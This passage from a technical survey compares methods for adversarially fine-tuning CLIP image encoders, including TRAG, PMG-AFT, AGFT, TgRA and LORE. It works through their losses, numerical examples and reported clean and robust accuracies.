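TRAG, Cui, Guan and Zhang's method, replaces the plain squared distance with a weighted one. Writing u for the difference between the student's and the original embedding, each first scaled to length 1, the penalty is

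$$u^\top M_x u.$$

If M were the identity matrix, this would be FARE's distance on scaled embeddings. TRAG instead builds M from the frozen text encoder. It makes small changes to the numerical input for each of 1,000 class names and finds the directions in which the text embedding moves most. It gives those directions more weight, assuming that they correspond to changes in meaning. For each image, TRAG averages the resulting matrices, giving the most influence to the class names that are most similar to the clean image under the original CLIP. The total weight across directions stays the same as for the identity matrix. Training combines this penalty with TeCoA's label loss.

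With ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet at 2/255, TRAG averaged 59.60% clean accuracy over 16 datasets and 35.09% under attack, compared with 57.09% and 29.34% for FARE. TRAG trains on the labels of ImageNet, which is one of the 16 datasets. Without ImageNet, TRAG's lead shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points on clean images and from 5.8 to about 5 under attack. On the other 15 datasets, TRAG recovers 59% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, and FARE recovers 49%.

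The weighting accounts for less than half of this gain. When Cui, Guan and Zhang used the unweighted distance in the same training procedure, with the label loss, the encoder reached 58.69% clean accuracy and 34.44% under attack, so the weighting adds 0.9 and 0.7 points respectively. Labels evidently help robustness when embedding matching limits the damage they do elsewhere. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses class information differently and improves average clean accuracy by 2.5% over FARE.

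TRAG also shows that the closest match to the original embeddings does not necessarily give the most robust predictions. Under attack, the average squared distance between scaled embeddings was 0.194 for FARE and 0.271 for TRAG, but FARE kept 39.7% of the original CLIP's correct predictions and TRAG kept 46.3%.

TRAG's advantage over FARE on clean images nearly disappears inside LLaVA. Averaged over the same four captioning and question-answering datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used, TRAG scores 72.4, FARE 72.2 and TeCoA 62.8. Under the stronger of two attacks at 2/255, TRAG scores 46.6 and FARE 45.3. LLaVA works as well with TRAG as with FARE, even though TRAG's penalty, like TeCoA's loss, ignores the embedding's length. The unconstrained length that Schlarmann and colleagues criticise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for TeCoA's poor results in LLaVA. A more likely reason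 is that TeCoA doesn't preserve the directions of the original embeddings.

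## Using the original CLIP's predictions on attacked images

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning (PMG-AFT) to stop TeCoA's label loss from fitting CLIP too closely to the training classes. Like FARE, PMG-AFT trains a student against a frozen copy of CLIP, but it matches class probabilities instead of embeddings and gives the frozen copy the attacked image instead of the clean one.

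### The three losses

Let p_θ be the student's zero-shot probabilities over the training classes and p_θ₀ those of the frozen CLIP. The loss on one image is

$$L_{CE}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta), y\right) + \alpha\, D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\right) + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right).$$

The first term is TeCoA's loss. The second, the guidance term, compares the student's predictions with the frozen CLIP's on the same attacked image. The third, the consistency term, compares the student's predictions on the attacked and clean images, much as TRADES does. The second and third terms each normally have a weight of 1.

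Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet for ten epochs at a budget of 1/255. Each step runs as follows:

1. Attack the student with PGD, maximising only the cross-entropy.
2. Run the student on the clean and attacked images, and the frozen CLIP on the attacked ones.
3. Update the student's image encoder to reduce the sum of the three terms.

The attacked images change at every step, so the teacher has to process them each time. An epoch took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA.

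### When the attack fools the teacher too

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so at the first step the two networks give identical predictions on every image, including attacked images that both misclassify. The guidance term is then at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. Only the label loss and the consistency term contribute to the first update.

Suppose there are two classes, and an attack makes both the teacher and the student give a dog picture a 90% probability of being a cat. The guidance term, which is the KL divergence between their predictions, is then zero. If the teacher were given the clean picture instead and assigned "dog" 90%, the divergence would be 1.76 and would pull the student towards the right answer from the start.

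Now suppose training has raised the student's probability of "dog" on a newly attacked picture to 40%. The label loss pushes the dog logit up relative to the cat logit, with a gradient of 0.60. The effect of the guidance term depends on whether the new attack, aimed at the student, also fools the teacher:

| Teacher's probability of "dog" on the attacked picture | Push from the label loss | Push from the guidance term | Total push towards "dog" |
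|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (still fooled) | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.17 |
| 80% (no longer fooled) | 0.60 | +0.43 | 1.03 |

If the teacher kept misclassifying the attacked image, these two pushes would cancel when the student's probability of "dog" reached about 48%, and the student would still predict "cat". The guidance term pulls the student toward the teacher's mistakes until attacks on the student stop transferring to the teacher, and only then does it become useful.

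Wang and colleagues do not report how often the attacks fooled the teacher during training, but their results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that it happened often. In their supplement, adding the guidance term to TeCoA's loss lowered robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 19.33% to 6.64%. With the consistency term also present, robust accuracy fell from 18.75% to 14.84% and then 6.25% as α rose from 0.5 to 1 and then 2.

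Wang and colleagues interpret lower robustness on the training dataset as a sign of less overfitting. But adding the guidance term raised clean accuracy on that dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, from 48.83% to 61.13%, so the student hadn't simply learned less about it. A better explanation for both changes is that the guidance term pulls the student towards the predictions of the original CLIP, which is accurate on clean images but almost always wrong on attacked ones.

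The supplement also offers a theoretical argument for the guidance term, that it maximises the mutual information between the two models' predictions. The derivation replaces a cross-entropy with a joint entropy. These are different quantities, though both are written H(·,·), so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### How much clean accuracy PMG-AFT recovers

The paper's clean-accuracy table has two wrong entries in the column for PCAM, a set of medical images. The column repeats the StanfordCars values, 37.89% for TeCoA and 48.24% for PMG-AFT, and the same error appears in Wang and colleagues' published conference paper. The supplement gives the PCAM values as 54.29% for TeCoA and 57.81% for PMG-AFT. These values reproduce the printed averages, whereas the repeated ones would give 45.97% and 55.12%, so the error doesn't affect the averages below.

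They cover 16 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet. The attack is ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images | 54.76% | 13.79% | – |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | – |
| With guidance term | 58.28% | 28.44% | 87% |
| With guidance and consistency terms | 55.72% | 32.04% | 67% |

Without Tiny-ImageNet, the shares are 84% and 71%. The guidance term recovers most of the lost clean accuracy but adds only 1.5 points of robustness, and robust accuracy falls on seven of the 16 datasets. The consistency term then adds 3.6 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, a trade-off also seen in TRADES.

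The guidance term recovers some accuracy that is lost even without attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet lowers CLIP's average accuracy by 5.2 points, 40% of the drop under TeCoA, because the encoder loses some of what it had learned about other images. A term that ties the student to the original CLIP should reduce this forgetting whether or not the images are attacked.

The best values of α and β depend on whether clean or robust accuracy matters more. Doubling α raised clean accuracy to 57.20% and lowered robust accuracy to 29.45%. Doubling β lowered clean accuracy to 54.19%. The supplement lists a robust average of 31.52% for this setting, just below the chosen setting's 31.95%. However, the 16 values listed for it average 32.52%, so doubling β seems to have produced the most robust student.

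The recovered share is much smaller in other set-ups:

- With larger budgets for both training and testing, it falls to 46% at 2/255 and 23% at 4/255. These figures are less certain because TeCoA's clean accuracy was higher at 4/255 than at 1/255, the reverse of the usual pattern.
- With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it is 18%, and PCAM accounts for all of it. PCAM has only two classes, and TeCoA scored below chance on it. On the other 15 datasets, PMG-AFT's average is 0.1 points lower than TeCoA's.
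- With ImageNet as the training set, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports average clean accuracies of 62.03% for the original CLIP, 51.35% for TeCoA and 54.25% for PMG-AFT, a share of 27%.

The PGD test also appears weak. The undefended CLIP kept 67.77% accuracy under PGD on STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, ten-step PGD with the same budget and architecture reduced it to 11.33%. PMG-AFT's 32% robust accuracy is therefore probably too high, although it also beats TeCoA in that stronger test (35.85% against 33.77%).

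### Giving the teacher the clean image

Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, keep the idea of matching the frozen CLIP's probabilities but compute them on clean images. These probabilities replace the labels in both training and the attack. The method has no separate label loss and no consistency term:

$$L_{CE}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta),\, q(x)\right), \qquad q_k(x) = \frac{\exp\left(\gamma s\cos(v_{\theta_0}(x), t_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\gamma s\cos(v_{\theta_0}(x), t_j)\right)}.$$

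The target q comes from CLIP's zero-shot formula, with the frozen image encoder and the logits multiplied by a factor γ ≤ 1. A γ below 1 softens the targets as a temperature of 1/γ would, so the student doesn't have to match the clean model's confidence on attacked images.

AGFT and the methods it competes with trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. The averages cover 15 datasets, including ImageNet, with 20-step PGD at 1/255.

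| Training | Clean | PGD | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.20% | 6.24% | – |
| TeCoA | 56.93% | 38.51% | – |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23% | 41.66% | 25% |
| AGFT | 61.35% | 46.57% | 48% |

AGFT recovers nearly twice the share and is about five points more robust. PMG-AFT's 25% is close to the 27% from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, so about 25% is a better estimate for training on ImageNet than the original 67%.

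This fits the argument that predictions on clean images make better targets, but AGFT also removes the label loss and softens the probabilities. None of these papers tests the argument directly by changing only the teacher's input in PMG-AFT.

### Using a different CLIP as the teacher

Another way to avoid a fooled teacher is to choose one with a different architecture. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that an attack on one version of CLIP often does little harm to another, which they call proxy robustness. Under 1/255 attacks targeting other versions, ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% on several datasets. When they attacked ViT-B/32 itself at 4/255 and 8/255, the other versions kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy.

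Proxy robustness means only that attacks on the student leave the other CLIP, its teacher, mostly right. An attack aimed directly at the teacher would still succeed. Unlike the copy in PMG-AFT, this teacher can correct the student from the first step.

Ordinary classifiers don't show this effect. Attacks on a ResNet-20 lowered a VGG-16's accuracy from 92.97% to 14.57%. Fu and colleagues don't know why CLIP models differ, but suggest that training the image and text encoders together lets different versions learn more varied representations.

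Their method, HPT-GPD, uses ViT-B/16 to teach ViT-B/32 in two stages:

1. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the student learns to predict on attacked images what the teacher predicts on the clean versions. The method keeps a running average of the student's weights, starting from the original ones.
2. At a learning rate of 0.05, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on the attacked images themselves. Each epoch starts from an equal mix of the student's latest weights and the average from the first stage.

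Fu and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' set-up, training on Tiny-ImageNet and testing on the same 16 datasets. They also reused the published TeCoA figures, including the wrong PCAM entry.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88% | 17.38% | – |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | – |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% | 64% |
| Second stage only | 52.31% | 38.06% | 41% |
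| Both stages | 57.75% | 35.16% | 83% |

Matching the other CLIP on attacked images gives the best robustness but recovers less clean accuracy than PMG-AFT. The first stage raises clean accuracy by 5.4 points and lowers robustness by 2.9 points. It combines clean targets with a low learning rate and weight averaging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's input either.

The 83% also includes some gains beyond the original ViT-B/32's accuracy, because the teacher, ViT-B/16, is a stronger model. The student ends up more accurate than the original ViT-B/32 on several datasets. On clean CIFAR-10 images, for example, it reaches 90.74%, compared with 87.43% for the original. With a stronger teacher, the recovered share can in principle exceed 100%.

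Fu and colleagues give a theoretical bound on the student's total error that includes the teacher's error on the images used to produce the targets. If those images are attacked, the bound grows when the attacks transfer to the teacher. The proof assumes that KL divergence and cross-entropy obey the triangle inequality, which they do not. For the distributions (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9), the KL divergence from the first to the third is 0.51, but the divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 0.24. The bound fails as stated, but the idea behind it is sensible, because a student that copies its teacher will also copy the teacher's errors.

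The robustness claims need more caution. Under AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD, still at 1/255, robust accuracy falls from 35.16% to 11.43%. Fu and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which uses gradients from both the student and the teacher, and the student's accuracy was 42.48%. This attack did less damage than plain PGD, so it is not a stronger test. Users deploy only the student, and adding the teacher's gradients makes the attack less effective against it.

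Making the teacher robust first did not help overall. When Fu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Tiny-ImageNet before using it as the teacher, the student became more robust on Tiny-ImageNet but less robust on every other dataset they list. The student evidently inherited the teacher's specialisation in Tiny-ImageNet.

### Training on web images and captions

The methods above all limit the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on a dataset of labelled classes. AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, replaces that dataset with a million image-caption pairs from the web. It trains the model to match each attacked image to its own caption over the other 255 captions in the batch. The attack perturbs all 256 images jointly to make this matching fail.

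A small test without attacks supports the choice of web pairs as training data. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 labelled ImageNet pictures lowered its average clean accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.03% to 60.46%, whereas fine-tuning on the same number of web pairs barely changed it (62.14%). The attacks are therefore the likely cause when AdvFLYP loses clean accuracy.

AdvFLYP can add two kinds of penalty. The logit-level penalty is PMG-AFT's guidance and consistency terms, with the batch's captions in place of class names. The feature-level penalty makes the same two comparisons between image embeddings. With u for an embedding scaled to length 1, it is

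$$\left\|u_\theta(x+\delta) - u_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\right\|_2 + \left\|u_\theta(x+\delta) - u_\theta(x)\right\|_2.$$

Again the frozen CLIP sees the attacked image, so the first distance is zero at the start of training.

On web pairs, the logit-level penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.94% to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy from 54.27% to 53.86%. The feature-level penalty left robustness almost unchanged and raised clean accuracy to 57.50%, recovering 42% of the clean accuracy that AdvFLYP lost without penalties. With both penalties, the student scored 55.84% on clean images and 37.74% under attack.

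The same penalties had different effects when added to TeCoA on labelled ImageNet. The logit-level penalty, which turns TeCoA into PMG-AFT, improved clean accuracy by 2.9 points and robustness by 1.7. The feature-level penalty improved each by less than a point, and using both was no better than using the logit-level penalty alone.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* attributes the difference to the attacks. Web images are varied and their captions are noisy, so attacks on the matching loss may move embeddings further than attacks on a fixed set of classes. Training on badly distorted embeddings could damage the encoder unless a feature-level penalty restrains it.

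The supporting measurement used 256 ImageNet pictures. An attack turned the original CLIP's embeddings by about 34° on average, AdvFLYP's by 6.8°, and those of AdvFLYP with both penalties by 5.6°. This shows that AdvFLYP keeps embeddings stable, but it doesn't show that attacks on web pairs distort embeddings more than attacks on labelled images do. Testing that explanation would require the same measurement for both kinds of attack.

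The captions could also explain part of the difference. Usually only one of 256 unrelated captions fits a picture, so the frozen CLIP's probabilities may contain little information beyond which caption is correct. ImageNet's class names include many similar animals, so the probabilities over them contain more information.

The two halves of each penalty may also have separate effects. In a smaller run with 100,000 pairs, removing the comparison between the student's own clean and attacked responses hurt clean accuracy in particular, but in PMG-AFT, adding that comparison lowered clean accuracy. The frozen CLIP therefore can't account for all of AdvFLYP's gain.

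Most of AdvFLYP's robustness gain over PMG-AFT doesn't require web images. Training with both penalties on ImageNet images and captions generated by a vision-language model gave 36.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.0 points above PMG-AFT and 0.8 points below the result for web image-text pairs.

### Output targets and feature targets compared

Suzuki and colleagues found that a latent target beat logits for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP. They tried four versions of their loss:

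| Target and distance in PMG-AFT | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KL divergence | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| Class probabilities, Euclidean distance | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| Features, Euclidean distance | 38.32% | 22.90% |
| Features, cosine distance | 52.98% | 24.53% |

The choice of distance function matters as much as the choice of layer. Switching it changes clean accuracy by 7.5 points when matching probabilities and by 14.7 when matching features, while the best versions for the two layers differ by only 2.7 points.

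The poor result for Euclidean distance on features is also suspicious. On Tiny-ImageNet, that student reached 56.05% clean and 28.12% robust accuracy, well above TeCoA's 48.83% and 19.33%, but its averages over all datasets were far lower. A penalty for moving away from the original CLIP's features should make the student specialise less in its training data, yet these results suggest it specialised more. The cause may be the weight of the penalty or unstable training, and the paper reports no separate tuning for each distance.

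The next table compares the studies. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except in the Tiny-ImageNet row, which uses PGD.

| Set-up | Teacher's input | No target | Output target | Feature target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 87.54% / 48.74% | 87.45% / 49.62% | 88.52% / 50.20% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet labels | Attacked | 46.99% / 26.96% | 55.71% / 31.95% | 52.98% / 24.53% |
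| CLIP, ImageNet labels | Attacked | 51.35% / 32.17% | 54.25% / 33.89% | 52.31% / 32.94% |
| CLIP, web captions | Attacked | 54.27% / 34.94% | 53.86% / 37.40% | 57.50% / 35.01% |

Only the CLIP rows add a consistency comparison to the frozen target. ARREST also computes its latent target from a clean image, so the target is a sound representation of the picture, whereas in the CLIP experiments the frozen encoder computes the target from the attacked image. As long as attacks on the student transfer to the frozen encoder, matching its features teaches the student to reproduce the shift in features that caused the error.

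CLIP's outputs can also carry more information about its features than a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs do. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, and its last layer trains along with the rest of the network, so many different latent vectors can produce the same outputs. CLIP's text embeddings stay fixed, and matching an image's similarities to 1,000 ImageNet class names can constrain nearly all 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32's image embedding. Matching CLIP's outputs can therefore preserve much of what matching its features would.

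Differences in loss weights make every row harder to interpret. Suzuki and colleagues weighted their latent loss far more heavily than their logit loss, while the CLIP studies used a weight of 1 for penalties on different scales. These experiments therefore don't establish that either layer is better in general. FARE's results do show that feature matching can preserve CLIP's clean accuracy well when the targets come from clean images. In the comparison in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, FARE had the highest clean accuracy of any fine-tuned model, 59.45%, but its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 21.92%. PMG-AFT reached 54.25% on clean images and 35.85% under the same attack.

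## Keeping clean accuracy from falling early in fine-tuning

A FARE student starts as an exact copy of the original CLIP, so its clean accuracy is initially the same. Khodabandeh and colleagues tracked clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, during fine-tuning at training budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. It fell sharply in the first steps, especially at the larger budgets, and the students did not fully regain it.

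### Why the first updates do the damage

At the first step, the student matches the teacher on every clean image, but an attack can push the student's output far from the target. The whole gradient therefore comes from attacked images. The update changes weights that clean images also use, and the loss starts correcting the clean outputs only after they have moved away from the teacher's.

In a student with two weights, a single update can reduce the error on an attacked image while moving the clean output away from its target. The student's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it starts from the frozen weights (1, 5). The clean image is (1, 0.2), so the target is 2. With an attack budget of 0.2, the attacked image (1.2, 0.4) gives an output of 3.2 and a squared error of 1.44. One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.71, 4.90). This reduces the squared error on the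 attacked image to 0.67, but the clean output drops from 2 to 1.69. The attacker now does better in the opposite direction, where the image (0.8, 0) gives an output of 0.57 and a squared error of 2.05, more than before the update. Both effects would shrink with a lower learning rate and grow with a larger budget.

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, saw a related effect without a teacher. They gave pretrained models a new last layer and fine-tuned them on new tasks. Validation accuracy rose from the first epoch when they trained without attacks, but with attacks at 4/255 it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech (varied objects), about epoch 25 on car models, and past epoch 30 on aircraft types. Longer delays correlated strongly (above 0.9) with larger final losses in clean accuracy. These models were slow to learn a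 new task, whereas a FARE student loses an ability it already had, but in both cases strong attacks at the start disturb useful pretrained features.

### Comparing every output with the teacher's clean output

TRADES-style losses have a further weakness, because they use the student's own clean output as a reference. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, in *Work in Progress*, a workshop paper of February 2026, replace that reference with the frozen model's output. Their baseline, TRADES-U, takes its clean targets from the teacher, much as LTD does, and keeps the usual TRADES term:

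$$D_{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\right).$$

Their own method, Teacher-guided Robust Adaptation (TgRA), changes one symbol, so that the frozen weights θ₀ supply the reference in both terms:

$$D_{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\right).$$

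Neither loss needs labels. Both are intended for making a model robust on a new kind of image that nobody has labeled.

Suppose the teacher and the student both give a clean dog picture a 90% probability of "dog" over "cat", and an attack lowers the student's probability to 10%. The second term, before the weight β, is 1.76 in both methods. In TRADES-U, its gradient pushes the dog logit up on the attacked picture with a strength of 0.80 and down on the clean picture with a strength of 0.40. At β = 6, the downward push is 2.4, and the first term does not oppose it because the student still agrees with the teacher. If the clean probability slips to 80% while the attacked one stays at 10%, the first term pushes the clean logit up with a strength of only 0.10, while the second pushes it down with a strength of 3.4. In TgRA, the teacher's output is constant, so the second term affects the student's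 output on the clean picture only through shared weights. Waseda and colleagues had already found the same problem in latent vectors and fixed it by holding the clean vector constant.

TgRA should also depend less on β. Like FARE's, its attack maximises the same divergence that training reduces, so the second term can never be smaller than the first. Raising β shifts weight from the clean image to the worst image nearby, but both keep the same target. In TRADES-U and TRADES, raising β instead favours a student whose outputs hardly depend on the input.

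Bianchettin and colleagues tested distillation from a frozen clean model on CIFAR-10. The teacher and student both started from a WideResNet-34-10 trained on clean images, and they fine-tuned the student for 30 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| β | TgRA clean | TgRA PGD | TgRA Square | TRADES-U clean | TRADES-U PGD | TRADES-U Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88.22% | 46.39% | 53.18% | 79.06% | 45.50% | 46.94% |
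| 8 | 87.95% | 46.87% | 53.29% | 76.12% | 44.93% | 45.48% |
| 10 | 88.11% | 47.30% | 53.63% | 73.49% | 43.67% | 43.67% |
| 12 | 87.89% | 47.47% | 53.55% | 66.65% | 39.32% | 38.52% |

Doubling β lowers TgRA's clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raises its accuracy under PGD by 1.1 points. The same change lowers TRADES-U's clean accuracy by 12.4 points and its robustness by 6.2 points. The training curves are consistent with the explanation. Clean accuracy under TRADES and TRADES-U drops in the first epochs and recovers poorly, while TgRA limits the initial drop.

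These results are preliminary, and the attacks are fairly mild. Bianchettin and colleagues used 20-step PGD, Square Attack and PGN, a gradient attack designed to transfer between models, but not AutoAttack. TgRA's accuracy under PGN was about 55%. ARREST, which used the same architecture but also used labels, was more accurate than TgRA on clean images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than TgRA's under PGD.

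The baseline also performs worse than its loss allows. LTD uses almost the same loss, with softened targets and labels in the attack, and scored much higher on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under attack. The experiment supports the claim that fixed references make a short fine-tuning run much less fragile, but not that self-comparison always ruins clean accuracy.

The usefulness of a fixed reference depends on the quality of the teacher's answers. When Bianchettin and colleagues added noise, blur and colour changes to the images, the teacher labelled pictures unlike those it was trained on. At the stronger of two settings, with β at 6, TgRA scored 64.19% without an attack and 33.18% under PGD, still ahead of TRADES-U's 56.64% and 26.74%. In a second experiment, the teacher received the original picture while the student received the corrupted one, and TgRA's scores rose to 72.72% and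 34.79%. At the milder setting, the same change raised accuracy without an attack by one point and lowered robustness by 2.4 points.

### LORE's constraint on clean embeddings

In TgRA the clean term keeps the same weight however far the student has drifted. LORE, which Khodabandeh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adjusts the weight during training. It keeps FARE's loss and adds a limit on how far each clean embedding may move:

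$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|v_\theta(x+\delta) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\|v_\theta(x) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2 \le \rho\left\|v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2 \ \text{for almost every } x.$$

The threshold ρ is usually 0.1, which lets an embedding move by up to 32% of its original length and so turn by at most 18°.

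Gradient descent cannot enforce such a limit directly, so LORE uses a Lagrangian, which adds each image's excess over the limit to the loss, multiplied by a non-negative weight λ called a multiplier:

$$\max_{\omega}\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|v_\theta(x+\delta) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda_\omega(x)\left(\left\|v_\theta(x) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2 - \rho\left\|v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2\right)\right].$$

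The encoder's weights θ minimise this expression and the multiplier's weights ω maximise it. When an embedding has moved beyond the limit, the bracket is positive, so maximising raises λ and increases the encoder's penalty for drift. When the embedding is within the limit, the bracket is negative and λ falls. ARREST's noisy replay also monitors drift on clean images, but it responds by suspending the attack.

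A separate multiplier for each training image would be unwieldy. LORE instead trains a small two-layer network that computes λ from the image's frozen embedding. Its last step is the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵇ), which is always positive. For each batch, training runs as follows:

1. Attack the batch with ten PGD steps, as FARE does.
2. Update the encoder five times on this batch, with the multiplier network fixed.
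3. Update the multiplier network once, using the remaining excess.

### One multiplier update

Suppose an image's frozen embedding has length 10. Its squared length is 100, so ρ = 0.1 allows a squared distance of 10. After the encoder updates, the clean embedding is at a squared distance of 18, an excess of 8, and the attacked one is at 40. For simplicity, let the multiplier network be a single number b, with λ = ln(1 + eᵇ). At b = 0, λ is 0.693 and the image's loss is 40 + 0.693 × 8, or 45.5.

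The update adds to b the learning rate (0.0005) times the excess times the slope of λ, which is 0.5 at b = 0:

$$b \leftarrow 0 + 0.0005 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 0.002.$$

This raises λ from 0.693 to 0.694, but if the same excess persisted for 1,000 batches, λ would reach about 3.1, and clean drift would count three times as much as the attacked distance. For an image at a squared distance of 6, the excess would be −4 and b would fall by 0.001. The real network changes many thousands of weights at once, so λ can move faster, and images with similar embeddings get similar multipliers.

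Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried a single multiplier for all images. It can enforce the limit only on average, so a few images may drift far if others stay close. Clean accuracy was about the same as with the network, but robust accuracy was markedly lower.

### Why a fixed penalty does worse

A simpler method would add the clean distance to FARE's loss with a fixed weight c:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|v_\theta(x+\delta) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2 + c\left\|v_\theta(x) - v_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

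Khodabandeh and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 1 on ImageNet-100 and compared them with LORE at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. The penalty protected clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness. LORE was more robust at similar or higher clean accuracy.

The weight c is hard to choose partly because, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a penalty weight sets the trade-off between two goals, not the level that either must reach. Finding a suitable weight can therefore take many full training runs. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude. None brought the average within a percentage point of 70% when used as a penalty weight, but 15 did when used as the step size for a multiplier. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate,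 compared with 74% for the one whose penalty weight brought the average closest to 70%.

Some compromises also can't be reached with any fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. But minimising cos(x) + c sin(x) with a fixed weight c always gives one end of the range. A weight below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives 0, which keeps sin(x) much further below the limit than necessary.

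This second argument may not explain LORE's advantage, because plain multiplier updates like LORE's also fail to converge on that problem. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates to reach the right answer. Timing is a more likely explanation. The allowance in LORE's bracket is a constant, so for any one image the encoder update is the same as with a fixed penalty of weight λ. The two methods can differ only in how the weight varies over time and between images. LORE's average multiplier was higher in the early steps, when drift was worst. A fixed weight strong enough for those steps would constrain the student just as much later, when a weaker constraint could let it become more robust.

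### LORE and FARE at each training budget

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and tested them on 13 other datasets against the two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack. The last column uses FARE as the adversarial baseline and the original CLIP's 64.0% as the standard accuracy.

| Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | Attack at 2/255, FARE | Attack at 2/255, LORE | Attack at training budget, FARE | Attack at training budget, LORE | Share recovered |
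|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 13% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 22.5% | 28% |
| 6/255 | 36.0% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 12.3% | 16.0% | 23% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% | 9.3% | 12.3% | 31% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 37% |

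LORE is ahead everywhere, and its lead in clean accuracy grows with the budget. But the robust averages at the bottom of the table overstate the robustness of both methods. On the two-class PCAM dataset, every encoder trained at 6/255 or above scores about 50% with or without an attack, the same as a model that always gives the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages of 7.1% and 8.7% in the last row fall to about 3.5% and 5.2%.

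With other encoders, LORE's gain over FARE ranges from small to very large. On ImageNet-100, a ViT-B/16 trained and attacked at 8/255 had 26.5% clean accuracy and 2.3% robust accuracy with FARE, compared with 70.5% and 17.8% with LORE. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on a different dataset, LAION, did badly with both methods, with clean accuracy of 17.0% for FARE and 28.2% for LORE. For a small DINOv2 encoder trained at 4/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 69.2% with FARE and 77.3% with LORE, with about the same robustness at that budget.

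The constraint can't lower the minimum FARE loss, because it only rules out some encoders, so the gains in robustness need an explanation. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the constraint steers training away from poor solutions in which the student has lost much of its pretrained knowledge.

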